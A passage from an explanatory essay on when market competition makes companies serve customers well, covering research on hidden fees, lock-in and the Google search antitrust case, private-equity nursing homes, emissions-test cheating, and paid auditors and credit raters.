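Jin and Leslie's later work on the same city gives some support to the idea that reputation keeps companies in check. In *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (2009), they found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to keep clean even without grades, though franchised branches tended to free-ride on the chain's reputation. A franchise owner keeps all the savings from a dirty kitchen, while the damage to the chain's reputation is shared with every other branch.

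### What the survivors are good at

These studies mostly concern firms that stayed open, but competition also works by closing firms. The productivity statistics that seem to show it closes the least efficient ones mostly measure a factory's output in dollars, so a factory can look productive either because it makes a lot or because it charges a lot.

Suppose one coffee roaster turns a given amount of beans, labour and gas into 110 bags and sells them at $9 each, while another gets only 100 bags from the same inputs but sells them at $10. The first is 10% more efficient, but the second takes in $1,000 rather than $990, so the usual statistics will rank the second higher.

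Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson separated the two in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008). They studied American factories making products simple enough to count in physical units, such as concrete, sugar, bread and roasted coffee. Efficient factories tended to charge less, so they passed some of their savings on to buyers. Efficiency helped a factory survive, but demand for its output, meaning how much it could sell at a given price, mattered more.

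Selection therefore favours profitability, as Alchian's argument would predict, and efficiency only as far as it contributes to profit. Whether this is good for customers depends on why a factory can charge more. Differences in the quality of the goods probably explain little of the variation in price, because the products in this study were chosen to be nearly identical. A factory's buyers may value reliable delivery, which is a service worth paying for. They may also have nowhere else to go, as when a builder needs wet concrete and only one plant is close enough to deliver it before it sets. Both kinds of factory survive, and we can't tell them apart from survival figures alone.

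### Where the pressure was strong

How often competition improves what customers get must vary by industry, and nobody has a reliable average. Hospitals are probably the best-studied case. *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe* (Timofeyev, Goldenova and colleagues, 2024) covers 14 studies from seven countries, published since 2015. Eight associated more competition with better care, one with worse care, and the other five had mixed results or found no connection. This count weights weak and strong studies equally, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that competition does nothing or the view that it reliably improves care.

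Some of the favourable results came after patients were given information to compare hospitals. Germany published quality data for its hospitals in 2008, and a study in the review found that competition was then associated with better stroke survival. The gains were largest at non-profit hospitals that specialised in a narrow range of services and at for-profit hospitals that offered a medium range. General hospitals, which handle much of the local emergency care, may not have had the means to respond.

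Competition on price depends less on published information than competition on quality does, because insurers can see what hospitals charge even if they can't judge a surgeon's skill. According to the American Economic Association's summary, hospital services in the United States cost on average 15% more where one hospital has a monopoly than where there are at least four.

Markets disciplined suppliers most when the people choosing could switch to another supplier and could see the quality that mattered, and when the supplier made money on each customer it gained. English hospitals in the 1990s had plenty of rivals, but their buyers couldn't see death rates. In the 2000s patients could see more, but a hospital that did hip replacements well attracted patients it lost money on.

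## When do companies profit without serving their customers well?

A company that needs paying customers can still treat them badly if they can't judge what they are buying, if they have nowhere better to go, or if somebody else is paying. Some companies do harm because their customers want them to, and some trading firms profit from people who never chose to be customers, but those are separate problems. An honest rival should be able to win over badly treated customers, but a lot depends on whether it can make money by doing so.

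### Customers who can't tell

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof worked out an extreme case, in which customers' ignorance destroys the whole market. His example is used cars. Someone who has driven a car for a year knows whether it is a lemon (American slang for a bad car). Buyers can't tell, so good cars and lemons have to sell at the same price.

Suppose used cars are worth between nothing and $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car should then be sold, but buyers can't tell the good cars from the bad. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the better cars stop selling, and the average remaining car is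 worth only $562.50 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on offer is worth less to buyers than they would have to pay, so no cars are sold.

The lost trades would have been worth $500 per car on average, and Akerlof counted this as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose. Sellers lose too, so nobody profits from bad service in this case. In milder versions, where enough good cars remain on sale to keep buyers interested, the owner of a lemon does profit. Akerlof also mentioned Indian housewives who had to pick out stones that somebody had deliberately added to their rice, matched to the grains in colour and shape.

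Sellers of good products have a reason to prove their quality, and a guarantee is often the simplest way to do it. If a good car will need $100 of repairs over the next year and a lemon will need $1,500, the owner of the good car can promise to pay for that year's repairs and charge $400 extra. The owner of the lemon would lose $1,100 by making the same offer.

If sellers can prove quality cheaply, buyers can also draw conclusions when a seller offers no proof. MIT lecture notes call this the full disclosure principle and present it as roughly the inverse of Akerlof's result. The owner of the best car gets it inspected. The owner of the second-best car then has to do the same, or buyers will group it with the worse ones, and so on until only the worst car has no certificate.

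Brands and chains help too, for the reasons Klein and Leffler gave. Akerlof noticed that American restaurant chains clustered along highways, where most customers are strangers. Online reviews now serve some of the same purpose. In *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011), Michael Luca found that an extra star on Yelp raised a Seattle restaurant's revenue by 5 to 9%. The gain went to independent restaurants, and chains lost market share as Yelp spread, presumably because strangers had less need of a familiar brand.

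Akerlof also pointed out that these remedies have a drawback. Where buyers trust few sellers, a reputation for honesty is worth a lot of money. In India, investors put their savings into new ventures largely because an established merchant house managed them, and a house known for honesty could earn a monopoly rent.

Guarantees and reviews also work only if customers eventually find out what they bought, and sometimes they never do. If a garage replaces a part that was working, the car runs as well as it would have anyway. The garage never has to pay out on its guarantee, and the customer may leave a glowing review. Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, used the term "credence" qualities for those that buyers have to take on trust even after the purchase.

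For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel sent one patient, who needed no treatment, to 180 dentists in Zurich. More than a quarter recommended treatment anyway. Dentists with open appointment slots did so more often. The number of other dentists nearby made no significant difference, as we should expect if patients can't tell which dentists are overtreating them.

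Second opinions can help, especially if the second dentist knows that someone else will do any treatment. Most of the Zurich dentists gave the right answer, so a patient who had been told to get a filling would probably have learned the truth by paying for another check-up. This works when diagnosis is cheap compared with treatment. Second opinions are less useful at the garage, where a mechanic may have to take the engine apart to find the fault, and by then the customer has paid for most of the work.

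### Charges that only some buyers foresee

Hidden charges can survive competition, even though they seem easier to fix because an honest rival only has to tell people about them. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows why this can happen even when advertising is free and the market is fiercely competitive.

Gabaix and Laibson give the example of inkjet printers. Manufacturers advertise a low price for the printer and make their money on ink. In one survey they cite, only 3% of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine. Someone who buys a $50 printer and prints ten pages a day at 10 cents each will spend $1,460 on printing over four years. Hewlett-Packard published its printing costs, but they took more clicks to reach from a printer's home page than any other information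 about it.

Suppose a device costs 100 to make and needs an add-on that costs 10 to make and sells for 40. When choosing a device, 60% of buyers don't think about the add-on, and end up paying for it. The other 40% expect the charge and avoid it by spending 10 or going to an equivalent amount of trouble.

A firm that sold the device for 100 would earn 30 on the add-on from 60% of its buyers, or 18 per device on average. Rivals would undercut it to win those buyers, and competition would push the price down to

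100 − 0.6 × (40 − 10) = 82.

At a device price of 82, the firm loses 18 on each informed buyer and makes 12 on each uninformed one, so it breaks even. An honest rival then enters and sells both products at cost, charging 100 for the device and 10 for the add-on.

| | Total cost from the usual seller | Total cost from the honest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer who foresees the charge | 82 + 10 = 92 | 110 |
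| Buyer who doesn't | 82 + 40 = 122 | 110 |

The uninformed buyers would be better off with the honest rival, but they compare 82 with 100 and go to the usual seller. So the rival truthfully advertises that its competitor's device will cost them 122 in total, and buyers believe it. But now that they know about the charge, they can buy the 82 device and avoid the add-on, for a total of 92. The advertisement saves each of these buyers 30 but doesn't win the rival any customers.

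Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. The usual seller has no reason to educate its customers either, since its gain of 12 on each customer becomes a loss of 18 once that customer learns to avoid the add-on. It also can't turn informed buyers away, because they look like everyone else until they decline the add-on.

So competition can remove all the extra profit from a trick without ending the trick. The money goes to the informed buyers, who pay 18 less than the honest price. In Hirschman's account, alert customers protect inattentive ones by threatening to leave, but here they have no reason to complain, because they are getting a bargain at the inattentive customers' expense.

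The result depends on the numbers, and honest pricing does best when a charge is expensive to avoid and most buyers already know about it. If avoiding the add-on cost 35 instead of 10, informed buyers would pay 117 in total with the usual seller, so they would switch to the honest rival once it advertised. If avoiding it cost 20, the hidden charge would survive only while more than a third of buyers overlooked it.

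A company can lose revenue by showing customers the full price upfront. The ticket-resale site StubHub included fees in its listed prices, then tested showing some visitors the fees only at checkout. Those visitors spent about 21% more and were about 14% more likely to buy, according to *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Tom Blake and colleagues, 2021). StubHub then switched to showing all visitors the fees only at checkout.

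Customers learn to pay fewer avoidable bank fees the longer they have held an account, according to research that the economists Gabaix and Laibson discuss. But new customers keep arriving, and banks keep inventing fees. Independent advice also helps, although advisers have their own incentives. Gabaix and Laibson complain that personal-finance magazines tend to recommend actively managing investments, which gives readers a reason to buy the next issue.

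Regulators can require sellers to disclose a charge or can cap it, as Singapore did with hotels' mark-ups on international phone calls. Gabaix and Laibson are wary of both approaches. A printer's running cost can be summed up in one number, but a bank account has so many possible fees that a disclosure law may just produce more small print. Simpler charges are easier to disclose. Since May 2025, American sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging have had to advertise a total price that includes mandatory fees. Because the rule applies to all of them, no seller loses business by being the only one to show the full price.

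### Customers who can't leave, or don't

Customers may know that a service is bad and still stay. The writer Cory Doctorow coined the word "enshittification" for a decline he sees in many online platforms. As he described it in *Tiktok's Enshittification* (2023), a platform starts by treating its users well, often at a loss. Once users depend on it, its owners make it worse for them in order to please advertisers and sellers. When those businesses depend on it too, the owners take more from them as well. Facebook users, for example, at first saw mostly their friends' posts, and then more and more advertisements and publishers' articles. Later, publishers had to pay to reach people who already followed them.

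Economists call the users' situation lock-in. If a customer values the time and contacts they would lose by moving to a rival at $50, the company can let its service become almost $50 worse than the rival's before the customer leaves. Doctorow chose platforms that had got worse, so his examples can't show how common the pattern is. There is also a respectable argument that lock-in does customers little harm, because companies that expect to profit from locked-in customers will compete to attract them. People then get their $50 in advance as a free or subsidised service, much as buyers got a device costing 100 for 82.

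Brian Viard's *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?* (2007) provides a good test of this argument. Until 1993, an American business that changed its telephone company had to give up its toll-free 800 number. As the end of this restriction approached, AT&T cut its margins on contracts that included toll-free calls, compared with contracts that didn't. Lock-in had apparently been keeping prices up, and customers who stayed also paid less once they could leave easily.

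In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the text advertisements that appear with search results. His evidence included a 2020 Google study of what would happen if the company made its search results worse. He found that the study showed Google could lower quality significantly without losing search revenue. He compared this to being able to raise prices without worrying about competitors, which is a classic sign of monopoly power.

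A study like this could miss users who drift away over several years. It also doesn't show that Google made its results worse, and the evidence on that is mixed. The ADM+S Centre's *A US judge just called Google the ‘highest quality search engine’* (2024) describes old screenshots of a search for "hotel" that Australian researchers collected. In 2013 the advertisements were in a coloured box and a separate column. By 2016 they looked much more like ordinary results, and by 2024 they filled much of the screen. But according to Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse*, German researchers who tracked results over time found that Google's had improved somewhat, though spammers kept finding ways around each update.

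Google's users could switch to a rival such as Microsoft's Bing in a few clicks. In its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), which summarises the judge's findings, the Justice Department attributes Google's hold on them to default settings. Google had 89% of the market, and it paid phone makers and browser companies to make it the default search engine. Few people changed the setting, and about half of all searches went through these paid defaults. Rivals therefore received fewer of the searches they needed to learn how to improve.

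The contracts also discouraged new competitors, which usually enter a market when a monopolist grows complacent. Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022, giving Apple a good reason not to build its own search engine. Venture capitalists treated search as a "no fly zone" for investment. Advertisers, the paying customers, did no better than users. Google set ad prices without considering what competitors charged, and often raised them by 5 to 15% at a time.

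In its appeal, described in MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026), Google answers that it won "fair and square" and that Apple chose the better product. It also points out that the judge didn't find that customers would have picked a rival without the contracts.

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), by Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, reports a field experiment that gives some support to both sides. The participants were Americans who search on desktop computers. When Google users had to choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points, according to an earlier version of the paper, so the trouble of changing a setting wasn't what kept most people with Google. But when the researchers paid people to use Bing for two weeks, those who accepted came to think better of it, and a third preferred to keep using it.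 The researchers also switched some people's default to Bing, and many never switched back.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that Bing's share would double if users were attentive, well informed and able to switch without effort, though Google would still be far ahead. In a summary for ProMarket, they explain that Google is better, but people overestimate how much better it is. Many of Google's users seem to stay because they have never had a reason to try anything else. A slightly better rival can't easily win them, since they won't notice that it's better.

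This suggests that a menu of search engines will change little, and that remedies have to get people to try the alternatives. The remedies Judge Mehta ordered in September 2025 are mostly meant to improve the alternatives. He banned exclusive contracts and told Google to share some of its data with qualified competitors. Google must also supply them with search results for five years, for up to 40% of their searches in the first year and a declining share after that. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and the government hasn't appealed that decision.

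He also let Google keep paying to be the default, provided that its partners can change the default every year. He accepted that banning the payments might increase competition, but he worried about the companies that depend partly on Google's money, and said he might reconsider if the other remedies failed. The Justice Department is asking the appeals court to overturn this decision, while Google wants the whole ruling thrown out. The court will hear both sides in January 2027, according to Perlman's *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (2026).

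The remedies have been slow to start. They formally took effect on 3 February 2026, but by late May Google hadn't had to hand over any data, according to MacRumors, because nobody had settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies qualified. In November the committee of experts overseeing the process was still advising the judge on how AI companies could receive Google's results (Koenig, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*, 2026). More than two years after the ruling, it is too early to say whether the remedies will give searchers a better service.

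### When nobody wants to leave alone

People may stay on a social media platform because their friends use it, even if they would prefer that it didn't exist. A search engine, by contrast, is about equally useful to someone whether or not their friends use it.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), with more than a thousand American college students and real money at stake. They first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. The average user wanted $59 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram. Economists would normally conclude that the platforms are worth about that much to their users.

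The researchers then asked students about a scheme that would deactivate the accounts of all participating students at their university, including their own. The average user would *pay* $28 to have everyone off TikTok and $10 to have everyone off Instagram. Students without accounts would pay more. On this measure, about 64% of TikTok's users and 48% of Instagram's were worse off because the platform existed.

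This is possible because each user makes life harder for anyone who leaves. A student who quits TikTok alone can't follow when people around them talk about what they saw on it. Fear of missing out seems to explain a good part of the result. The $59 therefore partly reflects the harm of being left out, which would disappear if everybody left together.

The experiment covered college students for four weeks, so we can't infer from it what adults in general would want, or for how long. Some students may also have been paying for other people to spend less time on their phones, which doesn't mean they were trapped themselves. But the answer changed sign when the question changed, which is hard to explain if people use the platforms simply because they enjoy them.

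An ordinary rival doesn't solve this problem. A better version of TikTok might win TikTok's users, but people who didn't use it would feel just as left out. These students wanted a whole group to leave at once, which a company would find hard to sell because each student would rather let the others pay for it. Smaller groups can sometimes arrange this without a company. For example, the parents of one school class can agree to keep their children off social media for another year, so that no child is the only one missing out.

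### Users who aren't the ones paying

Search engines and social networks get most of their money from advertisers. They still need users, because advertisers pay to reach them. But pleasing users earns these companies more only if those users use the service more as a result.

Suppose a free service has 1,000 users and earns $10 a month from each by showing them advertisements. Adding another advertisement to every page would raise this to $11 but drive away 50 users. Revenue would rise from $10,000 to $10,450, so the company adds it. Perhaps each of the 950 who stay would have paid $3 a month to avoid the new advertisement. Their combined loss is then worth $2,850 a month, over six times what the company gains, but the company sees only that 50 users left.

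In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012), Ron Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug that made Microsoft's search engine, Bing, show some users very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. A manager whose bonus depended on those figures would have had a reason to keep the bug. Kohavi and colleagues argued for measuring how often people come back instead, which better indicates whether the search engine is useful to them.

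Free services can still be good for their users on the whole. For *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans how much money they would accept to give up various services. The median answer for search engines was about $17,500 a year. Nobody had to give up search for that amount, and the question has the weakness that Bursztyn and colleagues identified, because it takes everyone else's behaviour as given. But being left out matters much less for search than for social media. Even if the real figure is a tenth as large, users get far more from search than they lose by scrolling past advertisements.

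The natural market solution is a paid version without advertisements. In the example, the company could charge $3 to remove the new advertisement and make more than the $1 it earns by showing it. This works well for services such as music streaming, which people use for hours and already expect to pay for, but less well for services they use for ten seconds at a time, because entering a card number may be more trouble than the advertisements. The people most willing to pay are also often richer, and advertisers most want to reach them, so the company may have to charge them a lot to make up for the lost advertising revenue.

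People who leave hospital for an American nursing home also have someone else paying for their care. Medicare covers short rehabilitation stays at rates the government sets. A home can therefore increase its profit by spending less on each patient or by admitting patients who need less care, as long as enough patients keep coming.

Private-equity firms have strong reasons to look for such savings. They buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell, Constantine Yannelis and Abhinav Gupta studied what happened to patients after these firms bought nursing homes.

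The homes admitted healthier patients under their new owners, so simply comparing death rates before and after each purchase would have made the care look better than it was. The researchers used distance instead. Most people choose a home near where they live, and whether the nearest one belongs to a private-equity firm shouldn't depend on how ill they are. So the researchers in effect compared patients who went to a private-equity home because it was close with similar patients who lived closer to another home.

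Going to a nursing home owned by a private-equity firm raised a short-stay patient's risk of dying during the stay or the following 90 days by about 11%. An earlier version of the paper estimated a 10% increase, equivalent to roughly 20,000 additional deaths over twelve years. Nursing assistants spent less time with each patient after a purchase, and patients were about 50% more likely to receive antipsychotic drugs, which can make difficult patients easier to manage but are dangerous for many old people. Meanwhile, the homes spent more on rent, interest and fees to their owners.

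The estimate applies to patients who choose a home because it is near, and they may differ from those whose families look further away. It also assumes that distance has no other connection with health. Sean Huang and John Bowblis used a similar method in *Private Equity Ownership and Nursing Home Quality* (2019) and found that care for long-stay residents in Ohio was no worse under private equity ownership. This counts against the idea that these owners make everything worse, but it doesn't contradict the mortality result, since long-stay residents are a different group. Gupta and colleagues describe the effects as nuanced.

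Patients can choose another home, and the government has published star ratings to help them since 2008. The same arrangement, in which the state fixes the price and patients choose, seems to have improved English hospitals. But someone leaving hospital after a broken hip may have only a day or two to find a bed, and can't easily judge the night staff from a website. Many of these patients will never choose a nursing home again, so the home loses little future business by disappointing them.

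Local competition still seems to matter. Ashvin Gandhi, YoungJun Song and Prabhava Upadrashta found in *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition* (2020) that after private-equity firms bought nursing homes, staffing rose in homes that faced strong local competition and fell in those that didn't. They concluded that private-equity owners respond more strongly than other owners to local market incentives. If that is right, a private-equity purchase could help patients in a city with ten nursing homes but hurt them in a county with only one.

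## Can competition make companies behave worse?

Printer buyers and nursing-home patients can lose out because they don't get what they thought they were paying for, but a driver whose old car passes an emissions test it should have failed gets what they wanted. The driver saves the cost of a repair and the garage keeps a customer, while the people who live along the road breathe the exhaust. A garage that fails such cars may well lose their drivers to other garages.

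The exhaust is an externality, like the roaster's waste in the river. The coffee drinkers merely didn't mind the waste, but the driver is asking the garage for a false test result. A second garage across the street may therefore make the air worse, because the two garages could compete for drivers by offering that result.

### Scruples that owners can't afford

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, the economist Andrei Shleifer (2004) argued that competition can spread conduct usually blamed on greed, such as hiring children or paying bribes, even among owners who dislike it. He assumed that owners value decent behaviour but do less of it when their income falls, just as they take fewer foreign holidays.

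Suppose a factory makes 100,000 pairs of shoes a year. Each pair costs $10 to make with adult workers or $9.50 with children, and sells for $11. The owner could earn $150,000 by hiring children, but prefers to earn $100,000 with a clear conscience. Then rivals start hiring children, and the price falls to $10. Customers get cheaper shoes, but the owner can now earn only $50,000 by hiring children, or nothing by refusing. Some owners will still refuse, but if the price falls any further, they will lose money until they close.

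Bribery can spread in the same way if it saves the company money. An importer who pays an official $200 to overlook a $1,000 tariff can undercut honest rivals, and neither party has any reason to call the police. But a bribe for a permit the company was already entitled to raises its costs, so rivals don't have to match it, and the company has a reason to complain. Shleifer applied similar reasoning to misleading accounts during the technology boom around 2000. Companies that exaggerated their earnings could raise money cheaply and buy other companies with overpriced shares, so a company with honest accounts risked a takeover.

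A company with some rent has more room to behave well. Shleifer's example is Nike, which earns enough from its name that protests can discourage it from using child labour. A subcontractor with no profit to spare can't afford to listen to protesters. It also can't wait for public opinion to reward better factories, because "in the short run people want cheaper shoes".

Shleifer nevertheless expected competition to improve conduct in the long run. Competition drives innovation and growth, and in richer societies shoppers spend more on decent behaviour and governments can afford to enforce their laws. He thought these societies' ideas of what is decent tend to improve as well. He also warned that conduct people condemn isn't always harmful. For some poor families the alternative to a child's wages is malnutrition, so a ban on child labour could hurt the children it is meant to protect.

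Shleifer's long-run argument is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how long the improvement takes, and part of it comes from law enforcement rather than markets. His short-run argument is also open to dispute. *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2022) examines the excuse that if I don't do it, someone else will. In their analysis, intense competition doesn't change the behaviour of profitable suppliers who judge actions by their consequences, though it may lower the standards of non-profits and unusually ethical suppliers. The English hospitals that had been giving hip patients better care than the price covered may be an example. A model by Thanassoulis suggests that the type of misconduct matters too. Markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if the firms respond to newcomers by specialising, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction.

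### Does competing change people?

The shoe factory's owner still disapproves of child labour after giving in and using it. Competition might also make people care less about doing right, and researchers have tried to test this in the laboratory.

In the best-known experiment, published by Armin Falk and Nora Szech in 2013, people chose between receiving money and preventing the death of a mouse. More people gave up the money when deciding alone than when trading in a market. Later researchers used other designs, got mixed results, and questioned how robust the finding was and what it meant. It is hard to interpret partly because people in a market bargain as well as compete, and may feel that the other trader shares the blame.

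In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) addressed the variety of designs by running many at once. They asked research teams around the world to design an online experiment with a competitive version and a control version, then randomly divided 18,123 people among 45 of the designs. In one design, people received 10 pence for each puzzle they reported solving. The competitive version added a 70-pence bonus for reporting more than another participant, and the researchers measured how much people exaggerated. In another design, people moved sliders on a screen, with or without a £10 prize for the best in a group of 25, and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

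On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.14. This effect is so small that if we picked at random one person who had competed and one who hadn't, the one who hadn't would have behaved better only about 52% of the time. The half of the designs that other teams had rated higher showed no clear effect.

The results also varied a lot between designs. Huber and colleagues found strong evidence that competition worsened behaviour in four designs and improved it in one. After allowing for chance, they estimated that the true effect had a standard deviation of 0.17 across designs, twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. A single experiment, such as the one with the mice, is therefore weak evidence about competition in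 general.

The participants were strangers playing online for small sums, and nobody who behaved well went out of business. The experiments test whether competition weakens people's scruples, and it seems to do so only slightly, if at all. They don't test Shleifer's argument, in which owners keep their scruples but can't afford to act on them. We need evidence from real businesses to test that.

### Shopping for a lenient test

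New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the fee. When researchers studied the system, the fee was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. A loyal customer's repairs bring in far more than the fee. A 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee needed over $2,200 of servicing and repairs a year, and garages typically keep about half of that income after direct costs. Owners whose cars failed the test were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

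Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests from 11,423 testing stations between 2007 and 2010. They couldn't observe cheating directly, so they compared the pass rates of similar cars at stations with more and fewer rivals within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks). Each extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points on average. Only 7% of cars failed, so roughly one failing car in 80 would pass if another station opened nearby. The first rival probably had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth.

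Garages choose where to open, so Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain that competition caused the difference. Mechanics in neighbouring garages might, for example, teach each other tricks. But several comparisons point to competition for customers:

- Some stations test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars or a university's vans. They have no customers to lose, and their pass rates didn't rise when they had more neighbours.
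- Owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch garages, and extra rivals didn't raise the pass rate for their cars.
- New garages, most of which stop testing within two years, responded to nearby rivals much more strongly than established ones.

Another clue is that competition raised pass rates more for cars whose faults were easier to hide. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, but this also resets self-checks that the car completes only after more driving. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could take the test with two self-checks incomplete, while newer cars were allowed only one, which made this trick harder. Each extra rival raised the pass rate for the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the rate for newer ones.

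Bennett and colleagues calculate that cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests over the four years if no garage had had a rival within 0.2 miles. That is a tiny share of the 28 million tests, but the dirtiest 5% of cars produce about half of all car emissions, so passing even a few of them can add a lot of pollution.

Local rivals are probably not the main reason for cheating, though. Earlier studies of older tests, in which inspectors measured the exhaust, estimated that garages passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing immediately passed under the stricter rules. Even a garage with no rivals nearby has a reason to please its customers, because they can drive further to another one.

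A fixed price seems to have helped direct competition between English hospitals towards quality. The fixed fee in New York also led garages to compete on what customers valued, but drivers cared most about passing the test. The hope of repeat business keeps sellers honest in Klein and Leffler's model, but it gave these garages a reason to cheat.

### Changing who pays the auditor

If inspectors cheat because the people they inspect choose and pay them, they should cheat less when someone else chooses and pays them. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat came close to testing this.

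Since 1996, many of Gujarat's more polluting factories have had to submit a yearly audit of their pollution. The factories used to hire the auditors themselves, and reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so auditors were apparently saving money by skipping some of the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a new audit system on about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each chosen factory and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the measurements. In the second year, the most accurate auditors also earned more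 than the least accurate.

The old system was largely a sham. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from their boilers, but the independent engineers found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Auditors who made up readings presumably chose ones that were legal but not low enough to look suspicious.

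Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories that weren't paying them. So the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this gap, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The researchers tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per factory and the costs at $1,300.

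This is strong evidence that auditors' conduct depends on their incentives, but the experiment changed several incentives at once. Duflo and colleagues can't separate the effects of changing the payer, the random assignment, the higher fee, the repeat visits and the bonuses. They think each change depended on the others. Without repeat visits, a factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. If factories could still choose their auditors, those known to be lenient would still win business, even with some checks. The pollution that auditors reported also jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect.

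Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the study. India's national audit rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, as Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports. It is too early to know whether the national rules will work as well as Gujarat's. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine them.

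### Grades that borrowers pay for

Credit ratings are set up like the old audits. When a company borrows money by issuing bonds, it usually pays an agency to grade how likely it is to repay. Investors rely on the grade, but the borrower chooses the agency and wants a high grade.

As with the garages, more competition can then make the ratings less accurate. Bennett and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Becker and Milbourn found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. This helped borrowers but made it harder for investors to judge the risk.

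Some agencies charge investors instead. Duflo and colleagues describe a study by Strobl and Xia that compared the grades the same companies received from a borrower-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The grades differed more when the borrower-paid agency probably had more business at stake, which would be hard to explain if the agencies simply used different methods.

A rating agency can't give everyone the top grade, because investors would stop believing its ratings and borrowers would have no reason to pay for them. This gives it some incentive to be accurate, which should be stronger where a few large agencies each have a valuable reputation to protect. But Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent American experience that even a very concentrated market doesn't keep reporting reliable without regulatory oversight.

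### What the paying customer doesn't want

Market discipline pushes companies to do what their paying customers want. It can get a driver a quick, cheap test, but also a dishonest one. Other people who want something different need regulation, liability or a different payer.

Shleifer was doubtful about regulation, because a government that tries to stop companies from cutting costs is working against competition and will often fail. New York checked its testing stations nearly 7,000 times in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, but some garages evidently still thought cheating was worth the risk. Making cheating harder may have done more, since competition hardly affected the results of newer cars, which were subject to a stricter rule on self-checks. Bennett and colleagues suggest that regulators might sometimes accept fewer competitors and higher prices in return for honest tests.

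Liability makes a company pay for the harm it does. If the roaster saves $20 by pouring waste into the river but owes the people downstream $30 in compensation, it will stop, even if its customers don't care. Its rivals face the same bill, so they can't undercut it by polluting. Liability works best when the victims can show who harmed them. Someone whose asthma gets worse beside a busy road can't tell which of ten thousand cars was responsible, or which garage passed that car in its emissions test.

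Changing who pays auditors helps only if the new payer wants accurate reports and somebody acts on them. Gujarat's regulator threatened to close factories, or had their power cut off, in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the legal limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Under the new audits, the dirtiest factories reduced their pollution the most, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

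## Does some of finance earn money without serving anyone?

The garages that passed dirty cars were giving their customers what they wanted, but some trading firms have no customers in the usual sense. They trade with their own money on public exchanges, and whoever takes the other side of the trade often loses money as a result. These firms are a small part of finance, and most of the industry sells products or services to customers.

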